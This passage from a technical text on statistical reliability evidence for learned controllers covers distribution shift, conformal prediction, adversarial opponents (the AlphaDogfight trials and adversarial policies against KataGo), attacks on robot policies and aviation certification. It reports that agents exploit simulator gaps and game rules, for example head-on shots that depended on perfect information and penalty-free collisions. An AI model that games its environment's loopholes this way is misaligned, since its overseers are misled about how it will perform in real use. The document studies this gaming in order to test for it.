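In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four controllers to make a robot arm put a green ball in a basket. Each made ten attempts in a room lit to about 520 lux, close to the light level in the training recordings, and ten more at about 45 lux. Together they succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 19.

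The cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, so in the dark room the front camera's images were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker. The controllers' performance there therefore does not show that they tolerate dark images well. In normal light, the front camera's images had 47% more saturated colours than the training recordings, although the light meter read about the same. Measured in lux, the dark room differed greatly from the training conditions and the normally lit room hardly at all, but the front camera's colours suggest that the normally lit room differed more.

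Defenders of distance bounds can reply that users can monitor the change even if they can't predict it. Comparing each batch of images with the training recordings, as Cowling recommends, would have revealed the colour shift. The tester could write operating limits into the claim, such as a range of image brightness or a maximum share of night work, and require the controller to stop or hand over when conditions pass them. The tester would then not need to forecast those conditions.

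Monitoring works well for slow changes in something a sensor can measure, but much less well for a rare and dangerous condition. If a new condition affects 5% of jobs, it takes 59 jobs to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and a monitor that tracks averages may need many more to detect it. The monitor also has to measure the right thing. In Cowling's lab, for example, a light meter would have raised an alarm on the wrong day.

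### Certifying whole runs with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses calibration runs to set a limit that the next run will probably stay within, whatever the distribution of results. Suppose a drone flies 19 calibration runs, and the tester scores each by the farthest the drone strayed from its planned path. If a 20th run comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding all the others. The drone therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within the largest calibration score throughout the next run. If every obstacle is farther from the path than that, the drone has at least a 95% chance of missing them all.

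For n calibration runs and a permitted error rate α, the limit is the kth smallest score, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the tester might have flown, and some sets give a limit that is too low. From a single set, the tester can be 95% confident only that at least 85% of later runs will stay within the limit. Raising that share to 95% takes 59 runs, as it does for any upper bound on the 95th percentile.

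The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the results. Independent runs under constant conditions are exchangeable, but distribution shift breaks the assumption. If the wind is stronger in use than during calibration, the new run is more likely to rank last, and its chance of exceeding the limit may be far above 5%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends conformal prediction to a new mix of known conditions by weighting each calibration score by p/q. This requires correct weights and the same two assumptions as ordinary reweighting. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that a tester usually has to estimate the weights, and that errors in them can make the guarantee less reliable. They add that methods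 based on distances, including Wasserstein distance, require the tester to know the permitted range of change exactly.

### Situations the controller creates

Changing a controller changes the situations it meets, even if the building, weather and task stay the same. For example, a drone that flies faster gets blurrier images. Calibration runs flown by an earlier version may therefore be weak evidence of the new version's reliability.

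Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, encountered this problem in a simulated overtaking task. A basic controller that ignored other vehicles crashed or left the road in 23 of 50 runs. They added a learned safety controller, which took over whenever an estimate of the car's safety fell to a margin set by conformal prediction. Of the five versions they trained, the one with the smallest margin (0.87) failed once in 50 runs, and the one with the largest (2.37) failed 11 times.

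The larger margin, which should have added caution, also made the safety controller take over earlier, in situations it had rarely met during training. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the controller sometimes acted unsafely in those situations. The comparison doesn't prove this, because conformal prediction gave the largest margin to the version with the least accurate safety estimates, and that inaccuracy could also explain the failures.

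To solve this, the team retested the combined controller in its final form and counted failures over complete runs. If k of N runs fail, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose 5th percentile is the exact one-sided 95% lower bound for N − k successes in N trials. All five versions together failed in 2 of 50 runs, which gives a bound of 87.9%. Conformal prediction therefore adds nothing to the ordinary calculation for a plain success rate, but it is more useful for setting a limit on a score, such as the drone's distance from its path.

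Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which calibrating a safe system makes it fail every time. A position x must stay at or above zero. In the engineer's model, a positive command raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's predictions for these runs have large errors, so conformal prediction gives a safety margin of about 1.34. To keep that margin in the model, the new controller gives a large positive command, which drives the real x below zero in every run.

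Few engineers would get the direction of a control wrong, so the example proves only that such a failure is possible. The proposed remedy is to change the controller in small steps and calibrate again after each one. Let r be the current margin, q the limit from the latest runs, and κ the most that the model error can change for each unit of change in the margin. The next margin r′ has to satisfy

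r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|

If r is 1, q is 0.8 and κ is 0.2, the smallest permitted margin is 0.83 instead of 0.8, to allow for the new controller's effect on its own errors.

The guarantee depends on κ, which is hard to know because it describes how sharply the real system responds. The theoretical value of κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run. The calibration method needs at least 600 runs per step to keep failures to 5% at 95% confidence, so for most robots nearly all of the runs would have to be simulated.

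### A stunt car outside its training conditions

It takes experiments to find out how far performance drops when conditions change. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller gives a fixed command in each of five phases and switches phases at tuned thresholds. An earlier paper had reported 90.11% success for the controller, which was developed on dry asphalt from one starting condition.

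Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials covering every combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the start, twelve pairs of switching thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. The car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, in 215 trials (18.7%). In 195 of these (16.9% of all trials), it had also stopped spinning and sliding by the end of the manoeuvre, which the team required for acceptance.

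The controller succeeded in 16.9% of the grid's trials, but this figure does not estimate its success rate in use. The grid also varied the controller's own switching thresholds, and half of the threshold pairs never produced an accepted turn. A quarter of the trials began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably before its suspension had settled, and none of those succeeded. At the best pair of thresholds, the controller succeeded in 54 of 96 trials, or 54 of 72 (75%) without the half-second starts. Much of the apparent collapse in performance therefore came from settings that a user might never choose.

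The effect of the weather is also unclear. Rain, which made the road most slippery, gave a slightly higher acceptance rate (22.6%) than clear weather (20.1%). Fog gave only 4.9%, but the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began in those trials, so either the fog or the rolling start could have caused the failures. The team also made two J-turns with a real car, and both came within 10 degrees of a full reversal. Both turns were slow and in a region where the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed, so they are weak evidence about the harder conditions.

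### New patients and a new racetrack

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which limit a measure of harm during training while increasing the reward. The controllers recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. The researchers grouped the patients by age and by type of diabetes and treatment, trained the controllers on one patient from each group, and tested them on nine others.

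On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both safety targets on average: blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time, and a clinical risk index below 5. On the new patients, none met either target. Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points for those seven algorithms. For the eighth, it was below 40% on both sets of patients.

Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient to reflect the scarcity of patient data, which makes this a severe test. They also tried adding a shield, a program that forecasts blood glucose and steers the controller away from actions that look dangerous. For one algorithm, the shield raised the time in range by 14 points among patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. Among those without a pump, it raised the same algorithm's result by only 4.5 points, and glucose levels fluctuated more. The shield's guarantee also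 depends on its forecasts being accurate to within a stated margin, which may not hold for a new patient.

In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) raced an autonomous drone on two tracks. The drone uses neural networks to detect the gates, but its flight controller is conventional and plans ahead using a model of the drone. The team had developed the system on the first track, which had 32 motion-capture cameras. Flying there on its own sensors, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap, 1.27% faster than Minchan Kim, the champion who won in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. On the second track, in a hangar without motion capture, the drone averaged 6.02 seconds a lap, and Kim's average was 3.65% lower.

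The drone's lead on the first track is very weak evidence. The drone flew only six laps there on its own sensors. Kim flew 196, and without one lap that took 15.75 seconds, his average would have matched the drone's 4.65 seconds. Kim's lead in the hangar is better supported, because the drone flew 45 laps there with times that varied little, and Kim flew 63.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion capture, because the second track also had a different layout, sunlight came through the windows, and the team had a less accurate map of the gates. The drone crashed four times in the hangar and not at all in its six laps on the first track. But three of the four crashes were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim had not raced against it on the first track. Kim recovered from two of those collisions.

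### Moving the camera on a robot arm

For robot arms, several tests suggest that moving a camera hurts performance more than changing the light. In the simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026), controllers succeeded 90% to 100% of the time under different shadows, colour temperatures and light levels, including 500-fold changes in intensity. But they often succeeded only when the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position, though the external camera could move farther. Cowling cites another simulated benchmark in which lighting changes were among the most damaging, so which change matters more may depend on the task and on how the simulator alters the image.

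Training can reduce the effect of moving a camera. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), moving the cameras to positions not used in training lowered the average success rate of π0.5, a general-purpose controller, by 16 percentage points in simulation. The average fell by only 0.8 points for a controller designed to work with different camera arrangements.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested the same idea on a physical robot. With the camera in a position not used in training, a controller trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand, and one trained to choose consistent actions across views succeeded in 14 of 30. The Wilson intervals are 7% to 34% and 30% to 64%, so the second controller was probably better but still failed about half the time. The consistency method succeeded in all 30 attempts at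 a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment, so a single figure for "robustness to camera position" would hide the difference between the two tasks.

### Testing for changed conditions

A tester can prepare for such differences by listing the factors that might change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides them into five kinds: the starting state, the observations, the way the machine carries out commands, the physics of the surroundings, and the reward. For a warehouse arm, changes in these might be a crowded bin, a displaced camera, a worn motor, a slippery bag and a new packing rule. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested changes in observations or in how the machine carries out commands.

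The list should also include when each change happens. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates changes present before a run starts from those that occur during it. An arm that works under a dim lamp may still drop an item if the lamp goes out halfway through a pick.

The tester then changes one factor at a time, running the controller from the same starting positions with and without the change. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) does this for 14 controllers on 8,000 simulated pairs. It reports both the overall change in success rate and the share of previously successful cases that fail after the change. The second measure can reveal harm that the first hides, because a change that causes ten failures and prevents ten others leaves the overall success rate the same.

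Some results will change by chance, so the tester should also repeat runs without changing anything. Cowling accidentally ran one controller twice from the same ten positions in similar light. The controller succeeded seven times in each set, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten positions. Ten runs per condition are enough to look only for large drops in the success rate, because they have a 95% chance of including a failure only if the failure rate is at least 26%.

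Varying one factor at a time can miss combinations that cause failures. When the stunt car began its spin at 10 metres per second, it succeeded in at least 37.5% of trials at each of the three heading thresholds. At 6 metres per second, it succeeded only at the lowest threshold. A tester who varied the threshold only at 10 metres per second would have concluded that the controller worked at all three.

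Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, but covering every pair takes surprisingly few arrangements. Six are enough for up to ten factors with two settings each. For five factors, the warehouse could use these:

| Arrangement | Light | Bin | Packaging | Camera | Gripper pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | tidy | rigid | in place | new |
| 2 | dim | crowded | rigid | in place | worn |
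| 3 | dim | tidy | soft | moved | new |
| 4 | dim | tidy | rigid | moved | worn |
| 5 | normal | crowded | soft | moved | new |
| 6 | normal | crowded | soft | in place | worn |

For any two columns, each of the four combinations of settings appears in at least one row. At ten picks per row, the test takes 60 picks, compared with 320 for all 32 combinations. If the arm fails often in one row, the tester needs further trials to find which combination is responsible.

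The report should give the counts and an interval for each condition, not just a total for all six rows. It should also record what reached the controller. For a camera, that means the exposure settings and a comparison of the images with the training data. To test whether the controller itself tolerates dim images, the tester has to lock the exposure, as Cowling advises.

The report should list the conditions that the reliability claim excludes and describe what happens when they occur. Suppose the trials put a robot arm's failure rate below 5%, but 2% of picks fall outside the tested conditions. If a worker takes over those picks, the 5% bound still applies to the rest. If the arm attempts them, all of them might fail, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises to 6.9%.

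## Unfamiliar strategies and adversarial opponents

An adversary is an opponent or tester that chooses its behaviour to make the controller fail. If a racing drone crashes whenever a rival slows down just before a gate, an adversary who notices this will slow down before every gate. The success rate measured against ordinary opponents can therefore be far higher than the rate against an adversary, even when nothing else has changed.

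### A win rate belongs to a pair

A controller has a win rate only against particular opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against another. If w(o) is the controller's win rate against opponent o, and p(o) is the share of its games played against that opponent, there are two ways to sum up its performance:

average = Σ p(o) × w(o)

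worst case = the lowest w(o) over all possible opponents

A drone that wins 95% of its races against each of 99 pilots and 5% against the hundredth has an average win rate of 94.1% in a league where it meets every pilot equally often. A rival team that can choose its pilot will send the hundredth, so the drone's expected win rate against that team is 5%.

Trials say much more about the average than about the worst case. Suppose the drone races ten pilots, drawn at random from a large league, 50 times each and never loses. The same 500 races support very different bounds, each at 95% confidence:

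| Claim | Bound |
|---|---|
| Average loss rate against these ten pilots | below 0.6% |
| Loss rate against the hardest of these ten | below 5.8% |
| Share of the league's pilots who would beat the drone more often than not | below 26% |
| Loss rate against a pilot from outside the league | none |

The second bound uses only the 50 races against the hardest pilot, whichever of the ten that is. The third uses a sample size of ten, the number of pilots.

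### When the opponent learns

These bounds assume that each pilot's chance of winning stays the same throughout the 50 races, which isn't true of a pilot who is learning. By the exact method, a drone that wins all 30 of its races has a lower bound of 90.5% on its win rate. But if the pilot worked out how to beat it during the 30th race, the drone may lose every later race. A sequential test doesn't solve this, because it accounts for early stopping but not for a later change in the win rate.

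A tester can get a valid bound by including the opponent's learning in each trial. For example, 20 pilots could each fly ten practice races against the same unchanging controller, then an eleventh that counts. If the pilots don't share what they learn, the 20 results are independent. They estimate the controller's win rate against pilots with ten races' experience, but not against pilots with a hundred. This method counts opponents rather than races, and Swift's 25 races in Zurich included only three opponents.

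### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the event, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Eight teams entered, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Heron's agent (the program flying the aircraft) then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0.

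Five wins in five trials would give a lower bound of 54.9% if the trials were alike, but these were not. According to Verdict, Banger said after four losses that "the kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" and that he would try something different. In the fifth fight he survived the first few passes by manoeuvring aggressively, then lost. So only one fight tested the agent against his new tactics, and one win in one trial gives a lower bound of 5%. Banger could learn during the contest but Heron's agent could not, and nobody knows how he would have done after 50 fights.

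War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) gives the score as 15–0. This is probably a count of shots, because a Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger over the five fights. Shots in the same fight are clustered trials, so this score doesn't justify raising the lower bound to 82%, as 15 independent trials would.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a trained F-16 pilot 5–0. Two agents therefore had the same perfect record against human pilots, though one beat the other in 16 of 20 fights.

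Lockheed Martin had chosen its entry carefully. The team ran 13 versions for 100 simulated fights against each of three opponents, picked for their resemblance to earlier versions of rival agents. This table gives wins minus losses for the submitted version and three others:

| Version | Earlier Lockheed agent | Conservative shooter | Aggressive shooter | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
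| 9b (submitted) | 49 | 36 | 49 | 134 | 36 |
| 11b | 47 | 43 | 36 | 126 | 36 |
| 11a | 46 | 36 | 37 | 119 | 36 |
| 10 | 43 | 12 | 36 | 91 | 12 |

Version 9b had the best total, but its worst result was no better than those of 11a and 11b. Against Heron it won four fights and lost 16, equivalent to −60 over 100 fights. The final used different starting positions, so the comparison is rough, but 9b's worst result against the three tested opponents was a poor guide to its result against a fourth.

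### Attacking head-on

Lockheed Martin's agent combined three separately trained policies, and a fourth network chose among them ten times a second. The first policy was rewarded for getting behind its opponent, the position that fighter pilots aim for. The team instead rewarded the other two, called "shooter" policies, for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. In the fights against the human pilot, the combined agent took aggressive shots from the front and the side.

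Heron's agent did this even better. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks, which pilots found impressive and alarming. The Navy commander explained that training rules prohibit shooting from the front because the aircraft may collide, so most pilots never develop the habit. A pilot approaching head-on has about three seconds to track, assess and shoot while avoiding the other aircraft, and the commander thought a human would be unlikely to hit. He said he would welcome such a system in his cockpit as an aid, but noted that the agent had perfect information throughout.

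Banger told FlightGlobal that he might not be comfortable flying where he could run into something, and that the agent exploited this. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the agents routinely broke two training limits, which forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and shooting from too far in front. He called this "exactly what we want" because the purpose was to explore tactics that people reject as too risky.

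The distance rule is also useful in combat because, as the Center for Public Integrity points out, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

### A real advance or a loophole

An unusual winning strategy can be a real advance that people had overlooked out of habit, or it can depend on something missing from the simulator or the rules. Both are common enough to take seriously. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review, which found that AI agents regularly exploit the fixed rules of games.

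The head-on attack has features of both. It broke a training rule, but the contest didn't include that rule, so it wasn't cheating, and it worked against many opponents. But the simulator made the attack easier and safer than it would be in the air. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of its nose, so the agent never had to aim a real gun. One degree is about 17 feet at a distance of 1,000 feet, so a sensor error of 20 feet in the opponent's position could turn a hit into a miss, but the simulator supplied every position without error. In Pope and colleagues' account of the scoring, aircraft lost only through gunfire or by flying too low, so a collision apparently carried no penalty.

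Four tests can help to tell an advance from a loophole.

The tester can first add the parts missing from the simulator one at a time, such as sensor noise, a realistic gun, debris and collisions, and rerun the same fights. If the win rate drops sharply when positions become slightly uncertain, the strategy depended on perfect information. Aircraft losses matter as well as wins. An agent that makes two head-on passes per fight, each with a 5% chance of collision, would lose its aircraft in collisions in nearly 10% of fights, even if it won every fight in the original simulator.

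The second test is to retrain the agent with the missing parts included. A good strategy can fail when noise is added simply because the agent was not trained with it. If the retrained agent returns to the same strategy and still wins, the case for a real advance is much stronger.

Third, the tester can let human opponents practise with and against the strategy under the same rules as the agent. Banger had trained for years under rules that banned shots the agent was allowed to take. If he closed the gap after a month of practice, the agent's advantage would have come largely from his unfamiliarity with the tactic.

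The last test is to try the strategy in a second, independently built simulator and then on real hardware, because a flaw in one simulator is unlikely to appear in the same form elsewhere. The US Air Force has flown AI-controlled fighters, and its test pilot Bill Gray told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

### Racing against several drones

An opponent can cause failures without trying to. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied drones racing several others on a shared course in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy against its own earlier versions and a varied set of other policies, a method called league play. They then raced it against Marvin Schaepper, one of the three pilots who had faced Swift. A crash ended a drone's race, and "completion" is the average share of the 21 gates a drone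 passed before its race ended.

| Setting | Policy: trials | Policy: completion | Schaepper: trials | Schaepper: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on the course | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| One against one | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 12 | 92% | 4 | 58% |

The policy won all five duels, which again gives a lower bound of 54.9%. The 12 trials in the last row come from only four races with three drones each. In one race, two of the drones collided, which let Schaepper finish second. The policy missed 21 of the 252 gates, and that one collision could account for all 21 misses.

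If it did, and the other ten drones finished, treating the 12 trials as independent would give a lower bound of 56% on the finish rate. But a collision can remove two drones at once, so it is safer to count each race as one trial. Three races out of four without a crash by the policy give a lower bound of only 25%.

Geles and colleagues conclude that human pilots take more risks under pressure, while the learned policy flies equally safely whether it is ahead or behind. Schaepper, who raced against the drones, also said that falling behind early pushes a pilot towards riskier flying. His crash rate therefore depended on the drones' speed, and he might have crashed less against slower ones. The races involved one pilot with two hours of practice, so they can't show what a pilot who had studied the policy would do. The drones also received everyone's position and speed from 42 motion-capture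 cameras, while Schaepper flew by onboard video.

The simulated results are more informative about the choice of opponents. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 four-drone races among policies trained in different ways. Policies trained alone on the course won most often but also crashed most often, failing to finish more than half their races. They had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds. Policies trained through league play averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that a team that cares only about first place might reasonably choose a policy trained alone.

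A third set of policies had trained together in groups of four. When they raced against their training partners, they avoided nearly all collisions by settling into complementary paths around the course. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%. A tester who had used only the training partners would have missed this drop.

League play did better, with about 90% completion in races between four copies and 56% between eight. Its advantage in the mixed races is harder to judge because its training opponents included solo-trained and jointly trained policies, and the test pool contained both kinds. The 64,000 races also involved only four trained versions from each method, so the results are precise for those versions but less certain for the methods themselves.

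In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) also found that drones trained by racing each other coped to some degree with opponents they had not met. But *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a drone trained only against the latest version of its opponent tends to forget how to handle earlier strategies.

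### Beating superhuman Go programs

The opponents in these races were trying to win, but nobody had trained them to find a particular policy's weaknesses. The clearest evidence of what such training can do comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played only legal moves. It had no access to KataGo's internal numbers, but it could query KataGo's network to see what it would do in any position. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary trained.

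The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, although KataGo was stronger than any professional. These results are good evidence that the adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo, because a program that was better at Go overall would not lose to amateurs.

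KataGo learned by playing against itself, so every opponent in its training was about as good as it was. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that such training may hide serious weaknesses, because a program whose only opponent plays the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Both worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but new adversaries still beat them:

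| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary | Adversary's computing power, compared with the defence's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | under 5% |

The second defence offered some protection. When the defended program searched much further before each move, the last attacker's win rate fell to 42%. The third defence used a different type of neural network, but the same general kind of attack also beat it.

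Tseng and colleagues gave exact confidence intervals for their win rates, and those intervals are valid for each pair of programs. The first defended program never lost to the original adversary, but that result didn't predict its 92% loss rate against a slightly altered one.

### Attacks on physical controllers

By 2026, researchers had found serious weaknesses in physical controllers as well as in Go programs, though mostly by changing the controller's observations instead of playing against it. The Go results alone might not apply to robots, because Go has fixed rules and perfect information.

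*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical experiments on two surgical subtasks. Deliberate changes to the policies' input images, some of which resembled ordinary changes in lighting, lowered the success rate by an average of 61%. The attackers had full access to the policies' parameters, which is realistic for openly released policies but not for every product.

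Other attacks needed less access to the target controller. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a visual pattern designed against one robot policy lowered another policy's success rate from 99% to about 37–42% without further adjustment. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), attackers caused safety violations in controllers whose internals were hidden, including one on a physical mobile robot. They needed only examples of the controllers' normal, safe behaviour.

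As in Go, defenders can repair a weakness and then face a new attack. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacking and defending programs revised their methods over eight generations, with 40 minutes per session. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and later defences recovered some of the loss. In 40 simulated drives along an empty road, the car reached its goal 18 times (45%), ran out of time 16 times and crashed six times. All 40 drives came from a single run with one shared defender per generation, so the 45% success rate is not a reliable estimate for other runs.

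These figures measure what happens when someone with a stated level of access tries to make a robot fail, not how often it will fail in ordinary use. A user who keeps the policy private and controls the room may face a much smaller risk.

### Testing against an adversary

An adversarial test needs a separate search for weaknesses, because ordinary opponents may never find them. For a racing drone, the procedure could be:

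1. State what an opponent may do and know. For example, a rival may fly anywhere on the course and study recordings, but may not interfere with the drone's sensors.
2. Freeze the controller and its hardware. Pope and colleagues found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, and that these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss.
3. Set aside some opponents that the developers never use in training. Race each one separately, and report the lowest win rate as well as the average.
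4. Train several adversaries against the frozen controller from different starting points. Fix the budget beforehand, in simulated races, computing power and hours of work by human pilots.
5. Choose the most successful adversary, freeze it, and measure its win rate in fresh trials, preferably on real drones.
6. After any repair, train new adversaries against the repaired controller.

The fifth step is necessary because the search results overstate the best adversary's success, just as choosing the best of ten controllers by their test results overstates how good it is. Suppose the best of 20 adversaries won 14 of its 20 simulated races during the search, but wins 15 of 50 new races with real drones. The defensible estimate of its win rate is 30%, with an exact 95% interval of 18% to 45%. If a pilot can copy the tactic, the tester should repeat the measurement with several pilots.

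*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar procedure to estimate how exploitable a policy is. It freezes the policy, trains an opponent until the opponent stops improving, and reports that opponent's success rate. A policy trained without opponents was easier to exploit than almost all policies trained in two-player games.

The sixth step is the easiest to skip. Wang and colleagues first found a simple trick that beat KataGo when the program did not search ahead. They blocked the trick with a fixed rule, looked for weaknesses again, and found the much more serious one. If they had tested the repaired program against only the original trick, it would have seemed safe.

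### When the search finds nothing

If the search finds no successful adversary, the tester has learned only that this method failed with this amount of searching. The controller's worst-case win rate could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%, because a better adversary may exist. Finding an adversary that wins 30% of its races, by contrast, proves that the worst-case win rate is no higher than 70%.

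The zero-failure rule doesn't help here, because an adversarial search doesn't draw at random from all possible opponents. Even if it did, the worst case could be a single strategy that random draws would almost never include.

The rule does apply to the search method. If 59 independent training runs with the same amount of computation all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of further runs of that kind would succeed. With ten runs, the limit is 26%. Neither figure applies to a run with twice the computation or a different method. In Go, Wang and colleagues found the simple trick with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, so a tester using 1% would probably have found it but could easily have missed the second weakness.

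A failed search can also mean that the adversary got stuck. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of the defended program seemed fairly resistant to the attackers trained against them. The last attacker then beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three had been no more robust than the final version.

A stated budget is still useful to a buyer who knows something about likely opponents. If a million-dollar search finds no weakness, a hobby racing team with a thousand dollars probably won't find one either. The argument is much weaker when opponents have more money than the tester, as in war. It also fails once a weakness is published, because using a weakness can cost far less than finding it. Human experts learned Wang and colleagues' strategy and beat several superhuman Go programs with it, without a computer's help during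 the game.

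## Using the evidence in safety certification

Even with confidence bounds and the results of adversarial searches, a regulator, an independent assessor or the manufacturer has to judge whether the complete system is safe enough to use. They increasingly base that judgement on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

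Suppose a university wants delivery robots on its footpaths. The main safety claim might be that the robots injure people no more often than the bicycle couriers they would replace. Smaller claims support it, for example that the robots seldom drive towards pedestrians and that the emergency brake works when they do. If a robot completes 299 runs without driving towards anyone, that supports the claim that it does so in fewer than 1% of runs. It is not evidence that the brake works or that the team has thought of every hazard.

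A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft's long service record meant it was safe. An assessor therefore has to check the evidence for each claim and also look for ways the claim could be false.

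### Aviation's one in a billion

European and American guidance for large aircraft allows at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low to confirm by flying. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

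This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because three computers running the same program produce the same error. The standard for airborne software, ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States, therefore sets no failure rate. For the most critical programs, it lists 71 objectives for how developers plan, write and check the code. For instance, they have to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. A neural network would meet the testing objective almost trivially, since every input goes through much the same multiplications. But its weights can't be traced to requirements, because nobody wrote one for each weight.

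The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance to fill this gap. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says it expects applicants to declare an operational domain, show that the training data represent it, and test whether the network handles new data and disturbed inputs. Regulators should ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift, cyber threats and misuse once the system is in service. The paper gives no failure rate for the learned part and no minimum number of trials.

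Stefani et al. (2026) point out that EASA's guidance also calls for "completeness", meaning that the applicant must demonstrate that the evidence covers the whole operational domain. Trials alone can't do this, because ten factors with five ranges each produce nearly 10 million combinations. The applicant therefore has to argue that it chose the right factors and that the network behaves predictably between the tested points. The second argument is hard to make for a learned controller.

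Most of this is still provisional. EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where a person may supervise remotely or be absent. Earlier issues covered only AI that assists people or works alongside them.

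The accompanying industry standard is late. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing it jointly with SAE International under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 their committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), was aiming for June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. The committee's study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so standards will probably cover policies trained like Swift's last. Ribeiro et al. consider such policies harder to certify because their actions are often unpredictable and their weights hard to interpret.

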